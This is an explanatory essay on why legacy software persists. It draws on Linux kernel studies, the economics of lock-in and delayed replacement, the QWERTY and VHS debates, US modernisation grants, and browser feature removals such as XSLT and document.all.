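The best-known evidence against entrenchment in software comes from the Linux kernel, the operating system's core program. The kernel consists of thousands of functions, short pieces of code that each do one job and call one another. *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2010) compared the network of calls between these functions with the network through which genes in the bacterium *E. coli* switch each other on and off.

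The two networks have nearly opposite shapes. In *E. coli*, a few genes control a large number of specialised ones, and about 90 percent of the genes in the network control no others. In the kernel, only about 12 percent of functions call no others, and a great many functions call these shared ones, according to *Biological Network Analysis*, slides by the study's senior author, Gerstein (2009). One example is "printk", which kernel code uses to print messages. Each high-level function and everything it calls on form a group, and these groups overlap by 81 percent on average, compared with 4 percent for the equivalent groups in *E. coli*.

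Yan and colleagues found that these shared kernel functions changed rapidly despite their many dependents, whereas the most connected genes in *E. coli* changed little. They attribute the difference to mutations being random and programmers' changes being deliberate. A random change to a gene that much of the cell relies on is usually harmful, but programmers can keep adjusting a function and the code around it until everything works again.

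Mark Gerstein, one of the researchers, said in a Yale press release, *Scientists Explain Why Computers Crash But We Don't* (2010), that even simple updates to a generic routine can be very disruptive. But he compared the kernel to city streets, where engineers concentrate on the parts with the most traffic. A function with many callers is riskier to change, but more people benefit from improvements to it and ask for them. Wimsatt and Schank's argument includes the risk but has no equivalent of this demand for improvements.

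Other software doesn't always follow the kernel's pattern. In *Software systems as complex networks*, Myers (2003) measured how often programmers revised each component of VTK, a library for drawing scientific images. Components with more direct dependents had slightly fewer revisions, with a correlation of −0.28, but they also tended to be smaller, so there may have been less in them to revise. Components that used more of the others had more revisions, and this correlation was much stronger, at 0.68, possibly because programmers have to keep updating a component as the ones it uses change.

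A blog post, *Does evolution conserve software code in a similar way to genes?*, also found that shared utility functions were among the least changed in four Python libraries. In Scikit-Learn, programmers had altered one such function once, while adding or altering its callers 527 times. However, the method favours this result, because a function's score rose each time one of its callers changed and it did not, so functions with many callers had more chances to score well.

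Together, these studies don't support a general rule that code with more dependents changes less. There is a weak tendency for it to change less in VTK, but the opposite is true in the kernel.

### What stays the same

According to Gerstein's slides, generic kernel functions were also more likely than specialised ones to persist from one release to the next. The functions with the most callers thus tended to stay in the kernel while programmers rewrote the code inside them. Zimmer (2010) likewise reports in *Linux Versus E. coli* that programmers had heavily rewritten the kernel's old functions.

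This suggests that dependence preserves a component's job more than its code. Code that calls "printk" relies on it to print messages, however it does so. The new IRS processing engine is a similar case on a much larger scale, because its output had to match the old system's.

In the Linux kernel, the interface often changes. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux, developers removed 171 "exported symbols" and added 523 during the main period for adding changes to version 6.17. These symbols are the functions and data that the kernel makes available to separately loaded modules. *Measuring the Evolutionary Rewiring of Biological Networks* (Shou, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2011) seems to show the reverse, with links between kernel functions changing more slowly than those in a family tree. But its rate is the number of changed links divided by the number of possible ones. Zimmer counts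 12,391 functions in the kernel, which makes about 77 million possible pairs, so even the paper's very low rate would amount to some 13,000 changed links a year.

The kernel's developers can do this because most of the callers are in the same body of code. A programmer who wants to change what a function expects can search for every caller and update them all at once. The maintainers of Colorado's payroll system can list most of their dependents but cannot edit them, because the bank and the pension fund run their own programs. They could rewrite the code that produces a payment file fairly freely, but would have to negotiate any change to the file itself.

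Maintainers who cannot see their dependents have the least freedom to change their code. They don't know which behaviours matter, so they may have to preserve all of them, including the accidental ones. Google's first fast hash function, for example, was hard to improve because its exact results had in effect become part of its interface. Browser makers have the same problem on a far larger scale, because they can't list all the web pages that depend on their browsers or repair those pages.

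None of these studies was designed to test whether visibility causes the difference, and other explanations are possible. For example, the kernel has many skilled developers, while many old business systems have hardly any. But visibility would explain why a function with thousands of callers can change every few months while a payroll file with one reader stays the same for decades.

Engineers can find hidden dependents, for instance by switching a system off briefly to see who complains. They can also stop people from forming new dependencies by accident, as Google did with random ordering, although Kennelly notes that this makes some hash tables slower to copy.

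Engineers who know what depends on a component still have to move those dependents. When Google's engineers introduced a better hash table, they could not convert all the old ones, because too many tests and some production systems relied on the old behaviour. They converted the ones they could, added checks to discourage new uses of the old tables, and kept lists of permitted exceptions to be shortened over time. Kennelly remarks that a list with a thousand entries may look inelegant but at least keeps the problem from growing.

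## Why is replacement put off even when it would pay?

Even when engineers know how to move everything that depends on the old software, someone has to decide that the move is worth the money. Organisations often postpone that decision for years. Some of these delays are mistakes, but others seem like mistakes only when people overlook part of the cost.

### One decision, worked through

Suppose an old system costs 10 million a year to run. A new one would cost 60 million to build and 4 million a year to run, saving 6 million a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, saving 6 million every year from now on is worth 6 / 0.05 = 120 million today. After paying for the new system, the organisation gains 60 million, provided the project is sure to work.

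Let p be the probability that it fails, leaving the old system in place and causing 100 million of disruption, such as unpaid staff and emergency repairs. A success gains 60 million. A failure loses the 60 million spent on building and another 100 million on top. The expected gain, in millions, is:

(1 − p) × 60 − p × 160 = 60 − 220p

| Chance of failure | Expected gain (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60 |
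| 10% | 38 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 27% | about 0 |
| 40% | −28 |

An organisation should replace its old system if it thinks the replacement has a one in five chance of failing, but not if it puts the chance at one in three. Few organisations can estimate the chance that precisely, especially if their staff disagree about what the old system does. Two sensible people could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

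The answer also depends on the other numbers. If building takes five years and the savings start only then, those savings are worth 94 million today instead of 120 million, and a guaranteed success gains only 34 million. But the case for replacement is stronger if we count the improvements that nobody can make to the old system, which its running cost leaves out. Böhm and colleagues describe many legacy systems as stuck in a maintenance mode, where the old technology severely limits new features. If the missing features were worth 2 million a year, a success would gain 100 million, and the project would be worth trying with up to a 38 percent chance of failure.

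These calculations count savings far into the future. A manager who counts only four years, perhaps because the budget plan ends then, sees 24 million saved for 60 million spent, and would reject the project even if it were certain to succeed. The savings take ten years to cover the building cost, or about fourteen if discounted at 5 percent a year.

### The value of waiting

An organisation that takes the long view may still do better to wait. Suppose the chance of failure is 20 percent, so that starting now has an expected gain of 16 million. Suppose also that a year's wait would reveal whether the project can work, perhaps because a similar agency is attempting the same migration. There is an 80 percent chance that it can, in which case the organisation gains 60 million one year later, worth 57 million today. If it can't, the organisation doesn't start the project and loses nothing. Waiting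 is therefore worth 0.8 × 57 million, or about 46 million, nearly three times as much as starting now.

The difference is the option value of waiting. Waiting has this value because the organisation can still start next year, but could not get its 60 million back if it started now and failed. Farrell and Klemperer's survey of switching costs and network effects lists this option value among the causes of inertia in adopting new technology. Even if the project were certain to work, a year's delay would pay if the cost of building were going to fall by more than 3 million in that time.

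Waiting pays only if something changes for the better. If the organisation learns nothing new during the year, the expected gain drops from 16 million to about 15 million, and it faces the same choice again. A loss that small is easy to accept every year, but after twenty years the gain is only 6 million in today's money. If the chance of failure also rises by one percentage point a year as people who understand the old system retire, each year of delay costs another 2.2 million. A small pilot project can often provide the same information sooner than waiting would.

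### Blame, and costs that fall on others

The manager who makes the decision also has a personal stake in it, because people can usually name who was in charge of a failed migration but not who to blame for a replacement that nobody started.

Suppose a project has a probability p of failing, and a manager gives the credit for success a weight of 1 and the blame for failure a weight of b. Going ahead is attractive to the manager only if (1 − p) × 1 is greater than p × b, so p must be below 1/(1 + b). If blame weighs nine times as much as credit, the manager rejects any project with more than a 10 percent chance of failure, even though the organisation would want all those with a chance of up to 27 percent.

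It is reasonable, however, for managers to fear blame somewhat more than they value credit. In this example a failure costs the organisation 160 million and a success gains it 60 million, a ratio of about 2.7. A manager who feared blame 2.7 times as much as they valued credit would make the decisions the organisation wants. Managers can also be blamed for delay, but usually after the old system has failed in public, as the states' unemployment systems did in 2020, and by then whoever postponed the replacement may have left.

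Costs and savings can also fall to different organisations. Suppose the old system has 100 dependents and each must spend 300,000 to adapt to the new one, or 30 million in total. If the project is sure to work, the owner and dependents together still gain 30 million. But the owner gets all the savings while the dependents only pay, so each dependent has a reason to ask for more time. The owner has to run both systems until the last dependent has moved, which costs 14 million a year instead of 10 million.

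The owner could use its savings from the replacement to pay the dependents' costs, if it knows who the dependents are. But public budget rules may not allow this, and a dependent may demand more than its costs if it knows the owner cannot finish the replacement without it.

Owners sometimes put off replacement because they see too little of what the old system costs. Navarrete estimated that outdated benefit systems cost $40 billion in 2020. Even a small part of that would be large compared with what a state spends on such a system, but little of it would appear in the budget of the agency deciding whether to replace one.

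### Everyone waits for everyone else

Dependents may put off moving even if they would all gain from it. Suppose two agencies exchange data in an old format. Each would gain 3 million if both moved to a new format, but an agency that moved alone would lose 2 million because it would have to translate everything it sent or received.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner published a model of this kind of problem in 1985. If each agency knows that the other would gain, one of them moves, confident that the other will follow. But an agency may not know what the other one wants. If it thinks the chance of being followed is q, moving first is worth 3q − 2(1 − q) million, which is positive only when q is above 40 percent. It would want better odds than that, because if it waits, it can still follow the other without risk. If each agency puts the chance at 30 percent, both wait, and the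 old format stays although both would be better off without it.

Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. In their model, a user who is keen enough switches whatever the others do, and less keen users then follow. The switch fails when everybody is mildly in favour but nobody is keen enough to start. Talking to one another solves the problem if all the users would gain from switching. If some would lose, talking can make a switch less likely, because the reluctant users can announce that they won't follow.

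Spulber goes further in *Unlocking Technology*, arguing that consumers can coordinate well enough to eliminate this kind of lock-in. That is plausible for a payroll system with 157 interfaces, whose operator can call everyone concerned to a meeting and set a date for the switch, but less so for users who don't know who the other users are.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

Farrell and Saloner considered users who already share a technology and are thinking of leaving it. The economist Brian Arthur asked how a market settles on one technology in the first place, and showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that random events can lock an economy in to a technology that is not necessarily the best one. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), illustrates this with cars that arrive on an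 island at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Drivers choose at random at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead, it becomes dangerous to drive on the other, and soon everyone drives on the same side.

In the full model, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each has to choose technology A or technology B and keep it. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A. The other half, type S, prefer B. Both technologies get better as more people adopt them, because experience leads to improvements. This is what Arthur means by increasing returns. The payoffs are:

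| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology. The a and b terms are what each technology would be worth with no other users, and r and s are what each earlier adopter adds. A person of type S will give up their natural preference and choose A when:

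n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

Suppose type S adopters value B at 11 points more than A, type R adopters have the opposite preference, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 2 points to its value. When A is six adopters ahead, its lead is worth 12 points, which outweighs type S's preference for B. From then on both types choose A, so its lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets six ahead.

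Until that point, A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, at random, like a coin toss. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online mathematical appendix, treats the two points of no return as the "absorbing barriers" of a random walk. One technology is certain to reach its barrier eventually, and with these numbers it takes 36 arrivals on average. If A is three ahead, its chance of winning is (3 + 6)/12, or 75 percent. That lead comes only from the order in which people happened to arrive, not from A's quality.

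The technology that wins can be the worse one for everyone. In another of Arthur's examples, all adopters are alike, and the first would get a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B. B improves faster as more people use it, and would be the better choice with more than about thirty users. But the first person chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and B never gets enough users to overtake A.

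Arthur's ideas became popular in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. His web page, *W. Brian Arthur*, quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying that Sun based its launch of the programming language Java on Arthur's ideas.

In Arthur's model, nobody can wait for a technology to improve, and nobody owns either technology or can change its price. Arthur made these assumptions to keep the analysis manageable and said he could relax them. People also keep their old equipment until it wears out, so nobody has to decide whether to replace a system that still works. The theory can therefore explain why a new state agency would join the payroll system that all the others use, but not why the state keeps that system. Switching costs and the risk of failure explain that better.

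### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. David (1985) told its history in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* to show how distant accidents can shape what people use today. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed if a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he spent years rearranging the keys to reduce jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics completed the layout.

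QWERTY's lead was still small at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Some competing designs had no typebars to jam, and a rival keyboard, the Ideal, had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

In David's account, touch typing settled the contest between keyboard layouts in QWERTY's favor. Its inventors adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start, in the late 1880s. Employers then had a reason to buy QWERTY machines, because typists knew the layout, and typists had a reason to learn it, because employers had the machines. Rearranging the keys was cheaper than retraining typists, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too. Similarly, new software often has to accept an old file format because changing the new program is cheaper than changing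 everything that already uses the format.

August Dvorak and a colleague patented another keyboard layout in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He thought firms had not paid for retraining because typists could then take the skill to another employer.

The claim that QWERTY is a costly mistake depends on the ten-day figure, which is unreliable. Even *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page that favours Dvorak's layout, concedes that the Navy experiments were biased at best and fabricated at worst. In the mid-1950s Earle Strong ran a properly controlled study for the US government and found no case for retraining typists. Even so, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) found the story repeated in major newspapers and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*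 (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that the layout was a deliberate and efficient design.

David's explanation of why everyone converged on one keyboard could still be right even if this criticism is correct. It shows why a new layout would struggle to get started, whether or not it was better. But without good evidence that Dvorak's layout is much faster, the history doesn't show that anyone lost much by staying with QWERTY.

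### Is lock-in a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are the main critics of the keyboard story, which they first challenged in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They challenged the wider theory in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that early choices have lasting effects, but not that this makes the results wasteful.

Liebowitz and Margolis see an economic failure only where an error is "remediable", meaning that people know, or could have known, of something better and have a feasible way to get it. An early choice is not a failure in this sense if it turns out as good as any other, or if it turns out worse than an alternative but nobody could have known that at the time. A state that wrote its payroll system in COBOL in the 1970s and now regrets it has not made a remediable error if it had no better option then and moving today would cost more than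 it saves.

By their reasoning, a firm should keep an inferior technology as long as running it costs less than the full cost of the new one. In the example at the start, the new system's full cost is 7 million a year, made up of 4 million to run it and 3 million for the money tied up in building it (5 percent of 60 million). An old system that costs 10 million a year is therefore too expensive to keep, if the replacement is sure to work. But if the old system cost 6 million a year, keeping it would be the right decision, even though the new one would be cheaper to run and the staff would be locked in.

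Liebowitz and Margolis also think remediable errors should be rare, because anyone who spots one can profit by fixing it. Their evidence is the competition between two video recorder formats, Betamax and VHS. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS had a larger cassette that could record for longer. RCA started selling VHS machines in summer 1977, and within months they were outselling Betamax. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had switched to VHS. Arthur had used the same contest as an example of luck deciding a market, and had repeated the popular belief that Betamax was technically better. Liebowitz and Margolis cite reviews that found little difference in picture quality.

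The success of VHS is good evidence that an early lead can be overcome, but most buyers in 1977 were presumably getting their first recorder and had few tapes to replace. The owners of VHS could also expect to profit from winning. A manager in a government agency cannot keep a share of the savings from a new payroll system, and may take the blame if it fails. So the argument that somebody will find it worthwhile to fix a costly mistake is much weaker for government software than for video recorders.

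Liebowitz and Margolis reasonably count the cost of arranging a better outcome as a real cost, but this risks circular reasoning, because any lock-in that lasts can then be excused as too expensive to fix. Their answer is that whoever alleges a failure should name a specific alternative whose benefits exceed all its costs. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, similarly argues that the issue is whether some other institution could have chosen a better standard, not just whether contemporaries knew of a better keyboard. David maintained in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that critics had misjudged what his theory implies for policy.

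### Telling costly lock-in from a sensible decision

One way to apply this test to an old system is to redo the calculation for somebody who would pay all the costs and receive all the savings over the new system's whole life. Suppose the chance of failure is 10 percent and the dependents must spend 30 million whether or not the project succeeds. If the owner expects to gain 38 million, the expected gain for everyone together is 8 million, so the replacement is worth doing. But a manager who counts only the first four years would reject it, and so would every dependent.

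Lock-in is costly when replacement would pay overall but not for the people who decide. The remedy is then to change their incentives, for example by paying the dependents or lengthening the period a budget covers. With a 20 percent chance of failure, the same project loses 14 million overall. Keeping the old system would then be sensible, however outdated, unless somebody found a safer way to move.

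The result is only as good as the estimates, which often come from people with a stake in the answer. Vendors have a reason to understate the chance of failure, and staff who maintain the old system may overstate it. Records of similar projects are a better guide. It also helps to ask people who want to wait what they expect to learn and by when. Waiting probably has no option value unless it allows time for an event that could inform the decision, such as another agency's migration finishing next spring.

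### What modernisation grants have saved

The US government has tried to deal with one cause of delay, the lack of money at the start. In December 2017 Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for agencies' projects up front and normally expects them to repay at least part of the money. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (July 2026) audits the results.

By June 2025 the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects. Agencies expected 24 of these to save a total of $1.06 billion, but so far they had saved only $13.5 million. Another 37 had aims other than saving money, such as better security. Agencies had cancelled the remaining seven.

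The total saved so far is small mostly because projects that account for 98 percent of the expected savings were not due to deliver them in full until fiscal year 2027 or later. But the expected total depends heavily on a few estimates. A single network upgrade at the Department of Agriculture accounts for $579 million of it, and had saved $4 million by June 2025. The Department of Veterans Affairs has cut its estimate for a new identity system from $210 million to $35 million, because it is still paying for licences that the earlier estimate left out.

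Completed projects are better evidence. GAO found six that had expected savings and had been finished long enough to judge. Two had met their targets or were on track, and four had fallen short. The largest shortfall was at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which expected to save about $48 million by moving its systems off an old mainframe but saved nothing. Leaving the mainframe reduced some yearly costs, but the move to rented cloud computers and the transition cost more than planned.

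The calculation at the start of this section leaves out such a result because it treats every project that works as a financial success. If the new system in that example worked perfectly but cost 10 million a year to run, the organisation would lose the whole 60 million. Each extra million in yearly running costs reduces the gain by 20 million.

Six projects are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and some were tiny. The General Services Administration, which runs the fund, objects that the review counts only savings, not the costs agencies avoided. GAO agrees that including avoided costs would raise the total, but the law requires it to report savings. Even so, four misses out of six give officials reason to distrust an optimistic estimate.

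The fund also does little about short horizons. Its 2018 guidelines told agencies to finish repaying within five years unless the White House budget office agreed otherwise, and to repay even if the savings never came. The fund later allowed partial repayment, but since May 2025 it has prioritised full repayment for new projects. If the organisation in the example had to repay its 60 million over five years, it would owe 12 million a year while saving 6 million.

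## Why do unwanted features stay in browsers, operating systems and processors?

Browser makers often want to remove old features and could delete the code quickly, but websites they have never heard of may use those features. If a removal breaks enough pages, users complain or switch to another browser, and the maker may have to restore the feature. Widespread use of a feature can in effect prevent its removal, even though the site owners have no formal say over the browser.

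### How browser makers count use

Chrome counts how often pages use particular features and reports the totals to Google, unless reporting is turned off. Engineers who propose removing a feature look first at the share of page views the removal would affect. In *Blink principles of web compatibility*, Byers (2017) gives rules of thumb for removals and puts total page views at about 771 billion a month, so even a tiny share is a large number of views.

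| Share of page views | Page views a month | Chrome's rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 771 million | Large |
| 0.001% | 7.7 million | Small but not trivial |
| 0.0001% | 771,000 | Still not to be taken lightly |
| 0.00001% | 77,000 | Generally trivial |

Seriously breaking 0.0001 percent of page views would frustrate someone about every three seconds. Chrome's engineers seem to have become more cautious. Jägenstedt (2014), in *Criteria for deprecation vs. removal*, put the working threshold for deprecating a feature at roughly 0.03 percent of page views, thirty times the 0.001 percent they usually apply now.

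The share of page views that use a feature is a poor guide to how much trouble its removal will cause. Chrome's engineers removed a way of loading images in a drawing format, although more than 0.01 percent of page views used it. Most of the damage was scattered missing icons, and nobody reported a problem for at least three releases. They also removed a function that opened a dialog box and paused the page until the user answered. Fewer than 0.006 percent of page views used it, but sites had no good substitute, and the removal caused a great deal of trouble, especially inside companies.

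Usage counts underrepresent companies, because many turn reporting off and their internal sites don't appear in surveys of the public web. Google's counts also miss other browsers built on Chrome's code and users in China, which blocks Google's servers. One feature, for loading locally stored files, appeared on 0.0000008 percent of page views, or about 6,000 a month. When engineers removed it without warning, they severely broke the systems of customers who ran public kiosks, and they had to restore it for those customers.

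Page views are also a poor measure of how much a feature matters to its users. Frontend Focus' *A short while ago, Chrome broke the web by disabling alert()* criticises Google for blocking pop-up alerts from embedded pages, a feature used in about 0.006 percent of page views. Teachers found these alerts valuable for showing beginners how to program.

Still, websites that depend on an old feature can't always prevent its removal. Between April 2013 and March 2017, Chrome's reviewers considered more than 200 proposals for changes that would break something, and approved some version of about 85 percent. Engineers presumably don't propose changes they expect to be rejected, so this rate overstates how easy removal is. The reviewers also generally refuse to let any single website block a change, even if Google owns the site.

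### A mistake in the standard

Sometimes so many pages rely on a mistake that browser makers write it into the standard. In the 1990s Microsoft added document.all to its browser, Internet Explorer, to give scripts a list of everything on a page. Other browsers didn't have it, so programmers wrote scripts that checked for it to decide whether to run code meant for Internet Explorer or code for other browsers. Some programmers used document.all without checking for it, and their pages failed in other browsers.

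Mozilla, which now makes Firefox, at first refused to add document.all because standard features did the same job. One user objected in the bug report that the only real standard was Internet Explorer's buggy behaviour.

The other browser makers eventually had to accommodate both kinds of page. Pages that used document.all without checking needed it to work. Pages that checked for it first needed the check to fail, because otherwise they would run code meant for Internet Explorer. Stachowiak (2009), an Apple engineer, told a standards mailing list that browsers went to "elaborate lengths" to do both. SuikaWiki's *"all"-named elements* lists the behaviour that the HTML standard now requires:

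| What a script does | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses document.all to find an element | Works normally |
| Checks whether document.all exists, with "if (document.all)" | The check fails |
| Asks for its type, with "typeof document.all" | "undefined", as if it did not exist |
| Compares it loosely with "undefined" (==) | They match |
| Compares it strictly with "undefined" (===) | They don't match |

*Strategies for standardizing mistakes* (ES Discuss, 2009) called document.all an "object that masquerades as undefined". Normal JavaScript objects don't behave this way, so the language needs a special exception for it. TC39's *Additional ECMAScript Features for Web Browsers*, the part of the JavaScript standard that covers such legacy features, requires browsers to keep supporting them but tells programmers not to use them in new code. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, where document.all originated,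 in 2022, but other browsers still have to support it.

### How Google removed XSLT from Chrome

XSLT is a language for turning data into web pages. A site can send the browser an XML data file and an XSLT stylesheet that describes how to lay out the data. Browsers support only the first version of XSLT, from 1999, and most developers now use JavaScript instead.

In August 2025 browser engineers proposed removing XSLT from the web, and that October a Chrome engineer put forward a detailed plan. Freed (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave security as the main reason. Chrome relied on libxslt, an ageing library that nobody had maintained for about six months of 2025. It is written in C, a language in which memory errors are common and can let a malicious page run its own code on a visitor's computer. Attackers had already found several ways to break into browsers through XSLT. The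 risk applied to all Chrome users, including those who never visited a site that needed XSLT.

XSLT usage was well above the usual threshold for removal. Scripts called it on about 0.05 percent of page loads, which is fifty times the threshold and, on Byers's total, nearly 390 million page views a month. Pages that simply linked to a stylesheet made up about 0.001 percent. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser*, gives a lower overall figure of 0.02 percent, which is still twenty times the threshold.

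Freed expected most of these sites to survive. About 75 percent of those that used XSLT showed no visible damage without it, and some already had a JavaScript library to fall back on. Adding one line of code fixed 82 percent of the sites that did break. That line loads a polyfill, a script that does the job of a missing feature.

Assuming that the broken sites get as much traffic as the others, a quarter of the 0.05 percent, or nearly 100 million page views a month, would break if no site owner did anything. About 17 million would still break if every owner who could use the polyfill added it. Even that is roughly twice the usual threshold, so Google was accepting more breakage than normal in return for better security, which Byers's principles allow.

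Many web developers strongly opposed removing XSLT from browsers. Tovey-Walsh (2025), in *Removing XSLT from the browser*, a blog post for the XSLT software company Saxonica, predicted that removal would break thousands of the company's own pages and perhaps tens of thousands of others. The makers of Firefox and Safari also supported removal, although some critics accused Google of acting alone. *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025) defended the Chrome team on the grounds that it had limited staff and time, and described the proposal as the start of a process that could easily take years.

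The most serious objection came from a company that supplies internet routers. Kharichev (2026), in *Request to retain XSLT support due to telecom CPE architecture*, explained that the company's management pages had relied on XSLT since 2011. Its devices stay in use for 7 to 15 years, and many of them cannot be updated. Freed replied that users could install a browser extension containing the polyfill. That would restore the pages, but users who may never have heard of XSLT would have to do the work instead of the browser maker.

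Another developer, Lawson-Perfect (2026), who works on the mathematics testing software Numbas, found the polyfill unsuitable because it was 1.4 megabytes and took a couple of seconds to load. Other people had written Numbas themes in XSLT, and Lawson-Perfect didn't want to make them rewrite their work. Lawson-Perfect admitted putting the problem off for a long time, until it became clear that Google would go ahead.

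Chrome's reviewers had approved the plan within five days, on condition that the engineers switch XSLT off early in test versions of the browser to find out what broke. The engineers planned to warn developers from late 2025 and, from August 2026, to let sites and companies apply for temporary exemptions. On 17 November 2026, less than sixteen months after the first proposal, Google released Chrome 158 with XSLT switched off. The exemptions end in August 2027. Microsoft planned to switch XSLT off in its Edge browser in December 2026, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge Retires Native XSLT* (2026).

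The first visible effects were minor. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026), an AI-written news article, reports a check of the sitemaps (lists of pages for search engines) of 50 well-known New Zealand websites. Of the 36 sitemaps that could be read, nine used XSLT and now appear as raw code when opened in Chrome. Search engines are unaffected because they read the underlying file. In *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn’t Broken*, Taylor (2026) advised site owners against unnecessary fixes.

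It is too early to call the removal painless, though. Internal company systems are harder to check than public sitemaps, and many of them may be using the exemption. Nintex, which sells software for automating office work, released fixes for its customers but also told them how to keep XSLT working in the meantime. The worst problems may therefore not appear until August 2027.

### Third-party cookies

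Google had much less success with third-party cookies. When a person visits a site, other companies can store these small files in their browser, and advertisers use them to follow people from one site to another. In January 2020 Google announced that it would phase them out of Chrome within two years. It postponed this several times, and in April 2025 it decided to keep Chrome's existing cookie settings.

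Removing these cookies was technically difficult because some sites used them for logins and payments as well as advertising. But Safari was already blocking them by default in 2020, so a browser could work without them. Google's position was different because it also runs a huge advertising business. Rival advertising firms and publishers feared that they would lose user data while Google kept its own, and they complained to the British competition regulator. In 2022 Google made legally binding commitments to the regulator, which included not removing the cookies until it had dealt with these concerns.

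When Google considered removing XSLT, it had to weigh broken pages against security. To remove third-party cookies, it also had to satisfy a regulator and an industry whose income was at stake, and a polyfill could not do that. Google built several replacements for the advertisers, designed for a browser without third-party cookies. Chrome still has those cookies, so Chrome Status, Google's list of changes to the browser, now includes plans to remove many of the replacements.

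### A false date and an old processor mode

Microsoft Excel has the same problem as browsers. It stores dates as numbers, counting from 1 January 1900. Number 60 is 29 February 1900, a day that never existed, because 1900 was not a leap year. The mistake came from Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet of the 1980s, and Microsoft copied it so that the two programs would number dates the same way.

If Microsoft corrected the count now, almost every date in existing spreadsheets would appear one day late unless somebody renumbered it. Keeping the mistake is plainly better, because it only gives the wrong day of the week for dates in the first two months of 1900, which hardly anyone needs.

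Intel's processors are a less clear case. They still start up in a mode dating from 1978, and software then has to switch them to the modern one. In 2023 Intel proposed a simpler design, X86S, that would start in the modern mode and drop several old ones. Ordinary 32-bit applications would still have worked, but older operating systems would not have run directly on the chip.

Intel confirmed in December 2024 that it had dropped its plan to remove the old modes from its processors. Two months earlier, it had formed a group with its rival AMD and several large customers to keep the two companies' processors compatible. Intel did not explain the decision in detail, but it had a commercial reason for caution, because customers who needed the old modes could have bought from AMD if Intel alone had removed them.

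### The Linux kernel's rule

The developers of the Linux kernel have a rule, which they usually express as "we do not break userspace". Userspace means the programs that run on top of the kernel. If a change to the kernel stops a working program from running, the developers treat this as a bug in the kernel and fix or undo the change, even if the program was relying on something it shouldn't have.

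Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, angrily enforced the rule in 2012 after a change to a video driver altered an error code and broke some sound programs. When the developer responsible blamed the programs, Torvalds replied that kernel developers must never do that.

The rule covers only the kernel's behaviour towards outside programs, not internal functions such as "printk". Developers also apply it only when someone reports a broken program, although Hyrum's law suggests that somebody may rely on any behaviour. The kernel has no equivalent of Chrome's usage counts, so developers sometimes remove an old feature and wait for complaints. If none arrive, the feature stays out.

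The rule makes some mistakes permanent, but it also lets people install a new kernel, with its security fixes, without worrying much that their programs will break.

### When removal succeeds

Unwanted features survive largely because people blame whoever removes one for what breaks, as they do after a failed migration, while the burden of keeping it is spread thinly. Nobody complains about the engineering time that document.all takes up, because each user's share of it is too small to notice.

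XSLT was different because Google could also expect blame for keeping it. If attackers had used a neglected library to break into people's computers, few would have excused Google on the grounds that some websites still needed it. The other browser makers' support for removing it also helped, because people tend to blame Chrome when a page works in Firefox but not in Chrome, but are more likely to blame the page when it works in neither.

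Removing a feature is also much easier when those who depend on it have a good substitute. Chrome's engineers tried for years to retire WebSQL, a way for pages to store data in a database. One partner convinced them that its application would become too slow without WebSQL. They succeeded only after building a fast new storage system and showing that a database could run well on it.

Many people who depend on a feature wait until the last moment to replace it, even when a substitute exists. Chrome's engineers contacted individual site owners before a change that would stop many mobile sites from scrolling, but this had almost no effect. They then helped the makers of the faulty library publish simple instructions that were easy to find in a search. The owners of almost all the affected sites fixed them within a week of the change reaching the public. The makers of Yoast, a popular WordPress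 add-on, removed XSLT from its sitemaps the day after Chrome 158 came out, although Google had given more than a year's notice.

A deadline for removing a feature works only if someone maintains the pages that use it. Byers warns that a substantial part of the web has no one maintaining it and will effectively never change.

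## Why do services keep running after their owners have left?

An engineer who finds an unowned server inside a company may not know whether it does something important or nothing at all, and everyone who knew may have left. Leaving it on then seems the safe choice. The engineer may have less information than browser makers, who don't know who maintains an old web page but can roughly count how often people visit pages like it.

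### Abandoned but still in use

In the experience of engineers at Google, an old system is unlikely to fade away on its own after its owners move to a new one, though owners often hope it will. Somebody has to remove it deliberately and, until then, keep it from failing at a bad moment. The engineers recommend giving the job to a team whose main goal is removal, because people who do it alongside other work nearly always put the other work first.

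Teams that use an abandoned system can't always help, because some don't know they use it. This happens even at Google, which keeps its code in a single repository and has tools to trace which parts depend on which. Where those tools fail, its engineers find hidden users through planned outages.

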